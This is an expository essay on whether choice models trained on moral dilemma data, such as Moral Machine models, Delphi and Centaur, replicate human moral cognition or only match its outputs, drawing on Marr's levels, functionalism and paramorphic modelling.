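# Whether a model trained on human moral choices replicates human moral cognition

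## Moral choice data, the models trained on it, and three meanings of "replicate"

Researchers have trained models on people's recorded answers to moral dilemmas, and the better ones predict new answers nearly as well as human disagreement allows. These models, called choice models, include both simple formulas and neural networks. Moral cognition is the mental activity through which people reach moral judgments and act on them. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a choice model replicates that activity or only its results. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use "replicate" in at least three senses.

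### One choice and its record

The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine Experiment*). In one case, the brakes have failed on a car carrying a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. If the car stays in its lane, it hits a concrete barrier and all four die. If it swerves, it kills five pedestrians who are crossing legally: a second baby, female athlete, female doctor and cat, plus a male athlete. The participant sees a picture of each outcome, with a skull marking every character who would die, and chooses by clicking on one picture.

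*Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) uses this case as a worked example to explain the file format column by column. The participant chose to swerve, killing five to spare four. Each case has two rows, one per outcome, and 41 columns. Twenty columns count the characters of each type, others describe the signal and the car's path, and a column named "Saved" records the decision as a 1 or a 0. The remaining columns show that the participant was in the United States, used a desktop computer, had reached the seventh case of the session and had opened the written description.

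The shared format has no column for the participant's reasons, doubts or feelings. The participant may have thought that a car owes its passengers protection, or may have made a mistake. Clicking on a picture meant choosing the deaths drawn in it, so a participant who clicked on the group they wanted to save would have left the same record. The site did record how long people took over each case, and *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) analysed those times, but the shared format does not include them.

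### From the trolley problem to forty million decisions

Moral Machine cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one party would save another, usually larger, one. Foot (1967) introduced the best-known example as a side point in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, onto another, where one man is working. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet most of us would tell the driver to steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. One explanation is that the judge needs the innocent man's death, while the driver merely foresees the workman's. Foot came to prefer the explanation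 that the driver must injure somebody either way, whereas the judge would injure one person to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged that explanation by giving the choice to a bystander who can throw a switch. A driver who does nothing kills five people, but a bystander who does nothing only lets them die, and Thomson thought the bystander was still permitted to turn the trolley. The bystander's choice is the switch case. In the footbridge case, there is no side track. You are standing on a bridge over the rails next to a large man whose body would stop the trolley if you pushed him off.

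Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put both cases to 70,000 people. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice at the switch and 51% on the footbridge. (Many studies call this answer "utilitarian", but other researchers dispute that label, and "sacrificial choice" is more neutral.) Awad and colleagues attribute the gap to two features found only in the footbridge case: the victim's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the sacrifice requires personal force against the victim.

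Thomson's rough test for whether an agent uses someone as a means is whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The agent could at the switch, but not on the footbridge. Thomson found the test too simple because of a loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the one man's body stops the trolley. The agent needs the man in that case, but turning the trolley still seemed permissible to Thomson. In the 42-country survey, 72% endorsed the sacrifice in the loop case, which placed it between the switch and the footbridge, and the order was the same in every country.

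These cases are useful for modelling moral choices because the number of deaths is the same in all three, but people's answers differ. A model whose only input was the number of deaths would have to predict the same answer for each.

The Moral Machine asks people to choose between two sets of deaths and varies who dies. *Inside the Moral Machine* recounts that the designers modeled the site on personality quizzes and built it to encourage sharing. Each side of a case has one to five characters, drawn from twenty types that include children, elderly people, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has thirteen cases. Twelve test six contrasts, with two cases for each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against less fit, and high against low social status. The thirteenth case is random.

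The software also varied three things: whether a group dies because the car stays or because it swerves, whether passengers are at risk, and what the crossing signal shows. These give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of every contrast. Awad and colleagues count about 26 million distinct cases, excluding the random ones. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

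Critics dispute how realistic such cases are, and Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute the apparent preference for treating lives unequally to the trolley format. The Moral Machine also never varies the two features that distinguish the footbridge case from the switch case. No character dies as the means of stopping the car, and nobody pushes anyone. A model trained only on the Moral Machine's forty million decisions therefore has no data from which to learn how those features affect people's judgments.

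### Training a model and scoring it

To train a model on choices, a researcher first turns each case into numbers, the inputs. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, took the 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions that set pedestrians against pedestrians and described each case to a neural network with 42 numbers. Twenty count the characters on the left, twenty count those on the right, one gives the side the car is heading for, and one gives the crossing signal. The label is the participant's answer, coded as 1 or 0. From the inputs the model computes a probability p that a participant will choose, say, option A. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how badly the probabilities fit the labels. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) used the standard loss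 for two-way choices, cross-entropy. For one answer it is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B. The loss depends on the answer and the predicted probability and on nothing else, so training favours any internal arrangement that gets the probabilities right, whether or not it resembles anything in a person's head.

A large enough model could store the training answers, so researchers score it on held-out cases, which play no part in training. Agrawal and colleagues trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. Kim and colleagues split each person's answers, training on the first eight and predicting the remaining five.

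Three scores are common. Accuracy is the share of held-out answers that match the option the model rates as more probable. Log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the answers people chose. It equals cross-entropy summed over the answers with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Correlation measures how closely the model's predictions rise and fall with the human figures across cases, on a scale from −1 to 1.

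Suppose 70% of people choose A in some case. A model that sees only the case must predict the same answer for everyone, so it can be right at most 70% of the time, by predicting A. If a second case splits people 90 to 10 and contributes as many answers, the maximum accuracy across both is 80%. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and an accuracy figure means little without it.

A model can also do well on one score and badly on another. Suppose one model gives A a probability of 0.70 in the first case and another gives it 0.99. Both favor A, so both have an accuracy of 70%, but their average losses are 0.61 and 1.39. A model that gave every case 0.50 would have a loss of 0.69, so the overconfident model does worse than a coin flip on this measure. Correlation can miss a different kind of error. If people choose A 20%, 50% and 80% of the time in three cases, and a model predicts 55%, 60%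 and 65%, the correlation is 1, even though the model favors A in the case where only 20% of people chose it.

Agrawal and colleagues estimated the highest accuracy a model could reach on their data by predicting, for every dilemma, the choice most participants had made. These predictions were right for 80.4% of decisions. Their neural network and their best formula both reached 76.8%, which left little room for improvement. The real gap is probably even smaller than 3.6 points, because the majority choices were calculated from the same decisions they were scored on, so the prediction is always right for a dilemma that only one person answered.

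Some of the noise is not moral disagreement. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 closely similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues treated the odd result as noise, which seems right, and their model was better for not predicting it.

The ceiling on predictive accuracy rises if the inputs describe the person as well as the case. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* estimates individual values as well as group ones, and *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) fitted separate parameters for each of 1.3 million people, using about fourteen choices from each. The distinction between individuals and populations also matters for replication, because moral cognition happens in individuals. A model of the whole population may be exactly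 right that 70% choose A, but that doesn't mean any one participant has a 70% inclination to choose A.

### Output match, function match and process match

Two systems have an output match when they give the same answers on the tested cases. For example, a device that stores only the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 matches a calculator on every question from that table, but not on 23 × 14, which the table doesn't include.

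Two working calculators give the same answer to that question and to every other, so they have a function match, meaning they compute the same mapping from questions to answers. They may still work differently. One might multiply digit by digit, adding 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230 to get 322. The other might double 23 to get 46, then 92, then 184, and add those three to get 322, since 14 is 2 + 4 + 8. A process match would require both to take the same steps.

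For moral choice, an output match means that a model gives the same answers as people on the test dilemmas. A function match means that it would do so on any dilemma, including the footbridge case, a hospital case with no vehicle, and cases nobody has thought of yet. A process match means that it reaches its answers through the same steps and representations as a person. Held-out scores measure output match directly. They are evidence of a function match only to the extent that the held-out cases represent all other dilemmas, and the Moral Machine's held-out cases come from the same generator as its training cases.

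Cognitive scientists usually describe the difference between function and process using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) summarise them in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The computational level is the abstract problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level is the representations and procedures that approximate this solution, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's own example was a cash register, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. Its computational level is the theory of addition, its algorithmic level is the rule of adding the units first and carrying whenever a sum exceeds 9, and its implementation level is the wires and transistors.

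Function match belongs to the computational level and process match to the algorithmic level. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* makes the same distinction between input-output mappings and the procedure that calculates them. Neither kind of match requires the same physical parts. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, described a mathematical formula, a piece of retina and a silicon chip as similar at the most general level of description of their function. A neural network on a chip could in principle share a process with a human brain despite having no neurons, but a shared function does not show that it does. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the same book, Marr complained that artificial intelligence researchers had long mistaken a program that performs a task for a theory of the task, because they did not take seriously the difference between what a program does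 and how it does it.

These terms don't fit Marr's levels perfectly. Marr's computational level also includes why a system computes what it does, which a mapping alone leaves out. It is also unclear which human mapping a model should match. Ku and colleagues recall the distinction between competence, a person's underlying ability, and performance, the behaviour one observes. Choice models learn from performance, including people's mistakes. If some participants clicked on the wrong picture, a model that reproduces their error rate fits the data better but reflects their moral views less accurately.

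Whether a model's process matches a person's also depends on how much detail the description includes. A person and a model might both "weigh the lives on each side", but a more detailed description can reveal differences even between people. One person may add up a value for every character, while another looks for a child and counts the characters on each side only if there is none. These two people will make the same choice whenever the side with the child also has the higher total value. Psychologists dispute even the broad outline of the human process, including whether it involves quick intuition, slower deliberation or both. Anyone who claims a process match has to specify the level of detail at which it is supposed to hold.

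### What moral cognition covers

Getting from a described case to an answer is only part of moral cognition, which starts earlier and continues afterward. A person first has to notice that a situation raises a moral question. Visitors to the Moral Machine skip this step because the site presents every scene as a dilemma and shows only the features its designers chose to vary.

People also infer intentions. Foot compares merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil for profit with gravediggers who pass on the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers want the deaths and the merchants only foresee them, but Foot expects us to count both as murderers. Someone who judges them both murderers has still distinguished the two intentions, though the verdict doesn't show it. The 42-country survey also cites evidence that the gap between how people judge accidental and intentional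 wrongs is smaller in some cultures and absent in a few small-scale societies.

Agrawal and colleagues found that participants penalised a group less for crossing illegally when it consisted only of children, and took this to mean that people hold children less responsible. That interpretation is plausible, but it is an inference from the pattern of choices, and the site did not collect judgments of blame.

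People's feelings can also differ from their verdicts. Everyone Thomson asked about the trolley driver agreed that the driver may turn the trolley, but some felt uncomfortable with the idea. They also disagreed about whether the driver must turn it or merely may, a difference that people cannot express by clicking on one of two pictures. People can usually say something in defence of a moral judgment, and they sometimes change the judgment when the defence goes badly.

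The motivation to act comes last. Participants in the Moral Machine only decide what a car should do in a hypothetical crash. Someone can sincerely judge that pushing the man off the footbridge is right and still be unable to do it.

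## The view that matching human choices is enough

A choice leaves out much of what happens when a person makes a moral judgment. But if a model gave people's answers to every moral question anyone thought to ask, including questions about blame, intentions, reasons and feelings, it would be hard to name anything it had failed to replicate. On this view, a broad enough match either is replication or is good evidence of it. The researchers who build choice models usually claim less, so the best case for the view uses four arguments first made about pain, moral agency, economic theory and vision.

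### Mental states as roles

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain is neither a particular kind of brain activity nor a particular kind of behaviour. It is whatever state plays the role of pain: bodily damage causes it, it interacts with beliefs and desires, and together with them it leads to wincing, complaint and avoidance. Putnam compared a mind to a machine table, which lists what a machine does, and which state it enters next, for every combination of internal state and input. An octopus could be in pain with a nervous system quite unlike a human one, provided that one of its states had the right place in the table. This theory is functionalism, and a defender of choice models could use it as follows:

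1. A mental state is whatever state plays a certain role among inputs, outputs and other mental states.
2. Any system whose states play the same roles therefore has the same mental states, whatever it is made of.
3. A model that matches people's moral choices closely enough has states that play the roles of human moral intuitions, principles and intentions.
4. Such a model therefore has the same moral cognition as people.

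Functionalism defines mental states by their roles. Philosophers dispute this definition, especially for conscious feelings, but anyone who accepts it cannot object that a network on a chip is the wrong material for moral thought. The argument is weakest in claiming that matching human choices gives the model states with the right roles, because functionalism requires the internal roles to match, and choices are only outputs.

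Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may feel alarm when imagining the push. That alarm may compete with the thought that five deaths are worse than one, so that the person hesitates, refuses and feels uneasy about the five afterwards. A model could predict the refusal from a single negative weight on pushing, without any internal competition or any state that plays the role of alarm. Putnam made a similar point against behaviourists, who identified mental states with dispositions to behave. He imagined "super-spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. If pain can exist without pain behaviour, then the behaviour is not what makes it pain.

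Functionalism sets a standard for matching the process behind human choices, and a good score on held-out choices is not enough to meet it. A defender can reply that more varied questions reveal more of the functional roles. A researcher could ask the person how sure they are, whether the man's consent would matter, and whether they would feel guilty. A model with a single weight on pushing would need something extra to answer each of these questions. The breadth of a match therefore matters more than its closeness on any one kind of case.

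### Questioning a machine about morality

In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the moral Turing test, which relies on breadth. Alan Turing had suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The moral Turing test restricts that conversation to morality. The argument for it is that philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral agent, so nobody can settle the matter by checking a machine against an agreed definition. The argument also holds that if interrogators cannot tell a machine from a person more often than by chance, they have the same grounds for calling either one a moral agent, and it concludes that the machine is one by this criterion.

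Allen and colleagues had doubts about their own test. A conversation rewards the ability to give reasons, which would suit a Kantian, but a utilitarian might care much more about what the machine does. They therefore considered showing the interrogator descriptions of actions by a human and a machine, with identifying details removed. The interrogator might still recognize the machine, however, because it behaved better than people do. To address this, they proposed asking which agent is less moral, and passing the machine if interrogators do not choose it more often than the human. They worried that even this standard might be too low, because people may want a machine to avoid ordinary human failings. The revised test also no longer measures replication, since a machine that behaved far better than people would pass it.

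In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that let the public ask moral questions in ordinary words. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) describes how the team built it. They started with Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on commonsense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. Delphi answers a phrase such as "helping a friend" with a short verdict such as "it's good". It can also agree or disagree with a moral statement. The team produced many of the training items for this second task automatically, by turning a rule such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into its opposite and reversing the answer.

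The paper's headline result is that Delphi gives the correct judgment 92.8% of the time on unseen examples, against 60.2% for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time. The two scores were measured differently. Delphi's is the average share of its worded answers that crowdworkers accepted as plausible on the two tasks (91.2% and 94.3%). GPT-3's is the average of two classification scores, measured without showing it any examples. When the researchers showed GPT-3 thirty examples first and had crowdworkers rate its answers, it scored 82.8%, which reduced Delphi's lead from thirty-three points to ten. When Delphi classified situations as good, bad or a matter of discretion, it matched the recorded label 80.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 40.6%.

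The crowdworkers' ratings resemble a moral Turing test in which the judge asks only one question and has no human answer for comparison. Giving a plausible answer is easier than giving the answer people would actually give, because several answers may be plausible.

Delphi's results on altered situations are better evidence for the view. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 cases that added to or changed the context of a simple action. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for the better of two versions of GPT-3. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. A system that had only learned to associate "killing" with "wrong" would have called all three wrong.

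Other small changes exposed Delphi's limits. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The order is sensible, but few people would set the limit so high. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers from the site, which added a disclaimer within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the team acknowledged Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Delphi could fail in these ways and still score above 90%, because random held-out examples contain few questions chosen to expose its errors.

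Some of the examples Delphi got right were not moral questions. *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a 2021 reply to the Delphi paper, cites Delphi's verdicts that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy and that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're Mormon. The first is medical advice and the second is a religious rule. Even a close match with human answers on such items is weak evidence that a model replicates human moral cognition.

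Jiang and colleagues write about teaching machines a "moral sense", but they describe Delphi as a descriptive model that makes "predictions about people's ethical judgments". In their abstract, they concede "pervasive biases and inconsistencies". They do not claim that Delphi reaches its verdicts by the same steps as a person.

Training a system on crowdsourced judgments can also serve to improve accuracy rather than to replicate human cognition. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, explain this rationale with Condorcet's jury theorem. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as more such judges are added. A model that learned the majority verdict could therefore be more accurate than the people it learned from. Schuster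 and Kilov deny that this reasoning extends to controversial moral questions. Where it does hold, the model is more accurate because it leaves out individual errors, which also makes it a less faithful copy of any one person.

### Prediction without a claim about process

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that the purpose of a theory is to predict things nobody has yet observed, so a theory should be judged by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain. Realistic assumptions cannot be what makes a theory good, he held, because every theory simplifies and its assumptions are therefore always unrealistic in some respect. His example was an expert billiard player. One can predict the player's shots well by assuming that the player knows the complicated formulas for the balls' paths and calculates them instantly, although the player only plays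 as if doing so.

A researcher who takes this attitude can say that people choose as if they added up values for the characters on each side, without caring whether they actually do. That is enough for some purposes, such as helping a government forecast how the public will react to a rule for self-driving cars. But Friedman's defence makes no claim about what happens in the player's head. It supports the conclusion that a model can be a good theory of choices without replicating the process behind them, but it doesn't show that the model does replicate that process.

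The best-known result of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), by Danica Dillion and colleagues. They compared ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, a model behind the first version of ChatGPT, with average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. This result made replacing human participants look more plausible than any earlier one had, and GPT-3.5 had not been fitted to those ratings in the way a choice model is.

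How impressive a correlation of 0.95 is depends on how much the scenarios differ. If the average human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points across the whole set, and the model's rating equals the human average plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.66, the correlation is 2/√(2² + 0.66²) = 0.95. Among scenarios whose average ratings are closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same errors give a correlation of 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.66²) = 0.60. A model can therefore separate murder from rudeness almost perfectly and still be mediocre at ordering the hard cases, where theories of moral cognition disagree most. Dillion and colleagues suggested only that language models might stand in for people on some topics and at some stages of research, and they set out caveats at length.

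Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a harder task, predicting the results of social science experiments, in work that *Nature* published in 2026. Their 2024 working paper covers 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. They gave GPT-4 the text that participants had seen, asked it to answer as people with various demographic profiles would, and compared its average answers between the conditions of each experiment. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of published results cannot explain the success.

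An effect is a change in people's answers when something in the question changes. Predicting effects therefore tests part of the mapping from cases to answers, which predicting a single set of ratings does not. The result is better evidence of a function match than Dillion's, but it concerns group averages, and most of the experiments were not about moral dilemmas. The working paper presents the method as an aid to running experiments on people and does not claim that GPT-4 thinks the way people do.

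### Centaur

Centaur has matched human choices across the broadest range of experiments so far. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it to predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can put into words. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments, including ones on gambling, memory, category learning and planning, into a text dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, so the model can use the person's earlier choices to predict the next.

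Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters fixed and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. Where a layer of Llama turns an input X into XW, the same layer of Centaur computes XW + αXL₁L₂, where W is the original weight matrix, α is a scaling constant, and L₁ and L₂ are narrow trainable matrices. The loss counted only the participants' responses, so training rewarded the model for predicting what people did and not for predicting the text of the instructions. The adapters amount to 0.15% of Llama's size, so most of Centaur's knowledge comes from the text on which Meta trained Llama. The ten million choices trained it to apply that knowledge to participants in experiments.

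The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average loss per response was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 64% for the response a person actually made. The loss was 0.58 (56%) for Llama and 0.56 (57%) for a collection of models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason did no better than plain Llama, so the gain came from the human data and not from extra training as such.

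Part of Centaur's lead comes from having each person's earlier responses as input. In two experiments where the team could estimate a noise ceiling, Centaur exceeded it, which is possible because the usual estimate ignores patterns across a session. When the team had Centaur predict each response without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models and reached roughly half the ceiling.

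Centaur also did well when the experiments changed. Psych-101 contains a planning task in which participants choose spaceships to reach planets and look for treasure. In a version that replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for the specialised model. On a gambling task with three options, Centaur's loss was 0.42, against 0.98 for the specialised model. The closest tasks in training had two options. The researchers also simulated whole sessions by feeding Centaur's responses back to it. On one gambling task it earned an average of 54.12 points, and people earned 52.78.

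Psych-101 contains no moral dilemmas, so the most relevant test here is on the Moral Machine. Binz and colleagues chart the losses and report that Centaur predicted the choices better than Llama, with a t statistic of −103.54 on 181,388 degrees of freedom. A t statistic grows with the amount of data, so it says little by itself about the size of the difference. The degrees of freedom imply n = 90,695 responses for each model, and the standardised difference is then

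d = t√(2/n) = 103.54 × √(2/90,695) ≈ 0.49.

The average losses differ by about half a standard deviation. The same formula gives 0.20 for the improvement over Llama on Psych-101, which matches the paper's figure. By this measure, training on gambling and memory tasks improved the prediction of moral choices more than twice as much as it improved prediction on the kinds of task in the training data.

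This transfer is remarkable, but it may have a less interesting explanation. Overconfident predictions increase the loss, and a model trained on ten million human choices learns how inconsistent people are. Centaur could therefore have improved a good deal on the Moral Machine by making its probabilities less extreme, without representing anything moral any better. The comparison is also with Llama, not with a choice model fitted to Moral Machine data, such as Agrawal and colleagues' network. Although the dilemmas were absent from Psych-101, Llama's training text probably included discussion of the Moral Machine, which had been famous since 2018, and the team's check for memorised material covered the experiments in Psych-101. The transfer was also not uniform, since on one of the other new tests, a long sequential decision task, Centaur's advantage over Llama was small enough to be chance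 (p = 0.144).

Critics have overstated what Centaur's makers claim. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) attributes to them the idea that replicating behaviour indicates some underlying alignment with the mechanisms of human cognition. Binz and colleagues do call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition", and they report that its internal activity became better at predicting brain activity, which invites that reading. But in the preprint, *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues had already called a model that predicts behaviour "a first step" towards capturing the human mind. In the published paper, they leave it to future research to "translate this domain-general computational model into a unified theory of human cognition". They also suggest studying the model's internals to generate hypotheses about people, which experiments would then have to test. Some critics object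 in principle even to treating predictive success as a step towards explanation.

### Why a hard task might force a similar solution

The view still needs a reason to think that success across so many tasks is unlikely without a shared process. Cao and Yamins (2021) give one from vision research in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. Researchers trained networks to sort photographs into categories, typically a thousand, without showing the networks any brain data. The networks' internal activity nevertheless predicted how neurons respond in several visual areas of the primate brain. Untrained networks did worse, and so did layers of the trained networks that corresponded to the wrong brain area. Cao and Yamins think such success would be close to a miracle if the networks and the brain had nothing important in common.

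Their explanation is the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the fewer the ways to do it, and the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. They count one task as harder than another if every solution to it also solves the other. A huge variety of networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can recognise a thousand kinds of object in real photographs. For moral judgment, the argument would be:

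1. The harder and more varied a task is, the more alike its workable solutions are.
2. Answering moral questions of every kind as people do is a hard and varied task.
3. Some model succeeds at it.
4. That model therefore probably works in much the same way as people do.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since proved versions of the principle for common types of neural network. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if stretching, rotating and shifting one network's activity turns it into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units correspond, apart from their order and scale. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, at least m/d of the units must correspond one to one, where d is the number of units in the earlier layer and m is the smallest number of them that any network of that design must use to do the task. For example,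 if the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80, at least 80% must correspond. A harder task raises m, so more of the units must correspond.

A further theorem implies that agreement at the final layer extends to the earlier layers, apart from rare exceptions. It holds for minimal networks, roughly those without redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that artificial networks and brains will probably inevitably converge when they are minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether learning tends to avoid the exceptions.

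This is the best of the four arguments because it is the only one that gives a reason to infer process from outputs. It also explains why a good score on the Moral Machine is weak evidence. Agrawal and colleagues' best formula, a short list of weights and rules, was as accurate as their neural network, a large web of connections. If two such different systems can do equally well, matching people on the task gives little reason to expect a human solution. Open-ended moral questioning is harder in Cao and Yamins's sense, since anything that could answer every moral question as people do could also answer the Moral Machine's. Delphi and Centaur are therefore better candidates, but neither has succeeded at that whole task.

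The comparison with vision is also loose. The vision networks learned to recognise objects, as the visual system does, and their match with brain data was a surprise. A choice model learns to predict people's answers, so it is less surprising when it predicts more of them well. Centaur's transfer to moral dilemmas is more surprising, so it is stronger evidence than its scores on familiar experiments. But a person facing a dilemma has to decide what to do, while Centaur has to estimate how likely various people are to press each key. Cao and Yamins expect different tasks to produce different solutions, so the argument is strongest where predicting a judgment requires making that judgment.

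They also call their method a heuristic and deny that every task has a unique solution. For some tasks, several solutions would have worked and evolution happened to reach one of them, so a model can do the task without resembling the brain. Moral judgment may well be one of these tasks. Societies differ in how much weight people give to intentions, yet people manage to live together in all of them. If people can meet the demands of social life while differing this much from one another, a model could probably meet them while differing from all of us.

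## The view that a fitted model shows what people weigh, not how they think

Many researchers who fit models to moral choices claim only that a good model describes how verdicts depend on the features of a case, such as how much it matters that a pedestrian is a child or that the car has to swerve. They leave open what happens in a person's head between seeing the case and clicking on a picture. On this view, a choice model can come close to a function match, at least for the kind of case it was fitted to, but it should not be taken as a process match.

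The view is older than machine learning. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) asked how clinicians combine test scores and symptoms into a judgment about a patient. "Mental process" might mean private experience, which nobody else can observe, or a physical event in the brain, which the instruments of 1960 revealed little about. Hoffman chose a third meaning, "a functional relationship which accounts for consistencies in response". By that definition, a formula that predicts a clinician's judgments well fully describes the clinician's mental process, which makes it too easy to conclude that a model replicates thinking. The word "paramorphic" suggests a more careful claim. In mineralogy, a paramorph has the chemical composition of another mineral but a different crystal structure. A formula can likewise give a clinician's answers without having the structure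 of the clinician's thinking.

Hoffman's basic formula predicted a clinician's judgment as a weighted sum of pieces of information, each expressed as a number. Large weights indicate, with some limitations, what the clinician emphasises. One serious limitation is that the weights can mislead when items are correlated. Suppose one item correlates 0.4 with a clinician's judgments, a second item does not correlate with them at all, and the two items correlate 0.707 with each other. The best-fitting weights are then 0.80 and −0.57. Hoffman pointed out that the second weight would be −0.57 even if the clinician had never seen the second item. Even the modest claim that the weights show what people weigh therefore needs some care, and it is safest where an experimenter has varied the features separately, as the Moral Machine's software partly did.

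### The standard model

Kim and colleagues built the weighted sum into a model of Moral Machine choices, and most later choice models resemble theirs. They describe each outcome by 24 numbers. Some count the characters who would survive, and others record facts such as whether those characters are passengers or are crossing on red. A table of zeros and ones then converts the 24 numbers into 18 more abstract features, including young, old, female, doctor, criminal, human and crossing legally. A girl, for example, counts once as human, once as female and once as young.

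Each person has a weight for each feature, positive or negative. The utility of an outcome, meaning its overall value to that person, is

u = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w₁₈λ₁₈,

where λ₁ is the number of times the first feature occurs among the survivors and w₁ is the person's weight for it. If u₁ is the utility of swerving and u₀ the utility of staying in lane, the probability that the person makes the car swerve is

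P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₀)).

This is the logistic choice rule. It gives 50% when the utilities are equal and approaches 0% or 100% as they move apart.

Suppose a girl is crossing legally and a male doctor is crossing illegally. A participant has invented weights of 0.4 for human, 0.6 for young, 0.1 for female, 0.5 for doctor, 0.4 for crossing legally and −0.2 for crossing illegally, with zero for everything else. Saving the girl has a utility of 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.5, and saving the doctor 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.7. The difference is 0.8, so the participant saves the girl with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%.

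The probability depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Utilities of 11.5 and 10.7 would also give 69%, so we cannot tell from people's choices how much they value a life in absolute terms. If we double every weight, the difference becomes 1.6 and the probability rises to 83%. A participant with doubled weights might care twice as much about these features, or might care the same amount and be less prone to hesitation and slips, and the formula gives the same probabilities in both cases.

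The last part of the model connects individuals to a group, such as a country. Kim and colleagues assume that people's weights follow a multivariate normal distribution, wᵢ ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g), where w^g is the group's average weights and Σ^g describes how much people differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. If people who put a high weight on infants usually put a high weight on pregnant women too, then a person's answer about a stroller is also evidence of the weight they put on pregnant women. The group information is needed because each person makes only eight two-way choices, which are far too few to determine eighteen weights.

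To test how much the group contributes, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to samples of between 4 and 128 people and compared it with three simpler models. Two of these gave everybody the same weights, and their accuracy rose as the sample grew. The third estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone, so larger samples did not improve it. The full model improved steadily. This is good for prediction, but it also means that the model's estimate of one person's moral values comes largely from other people's answers.

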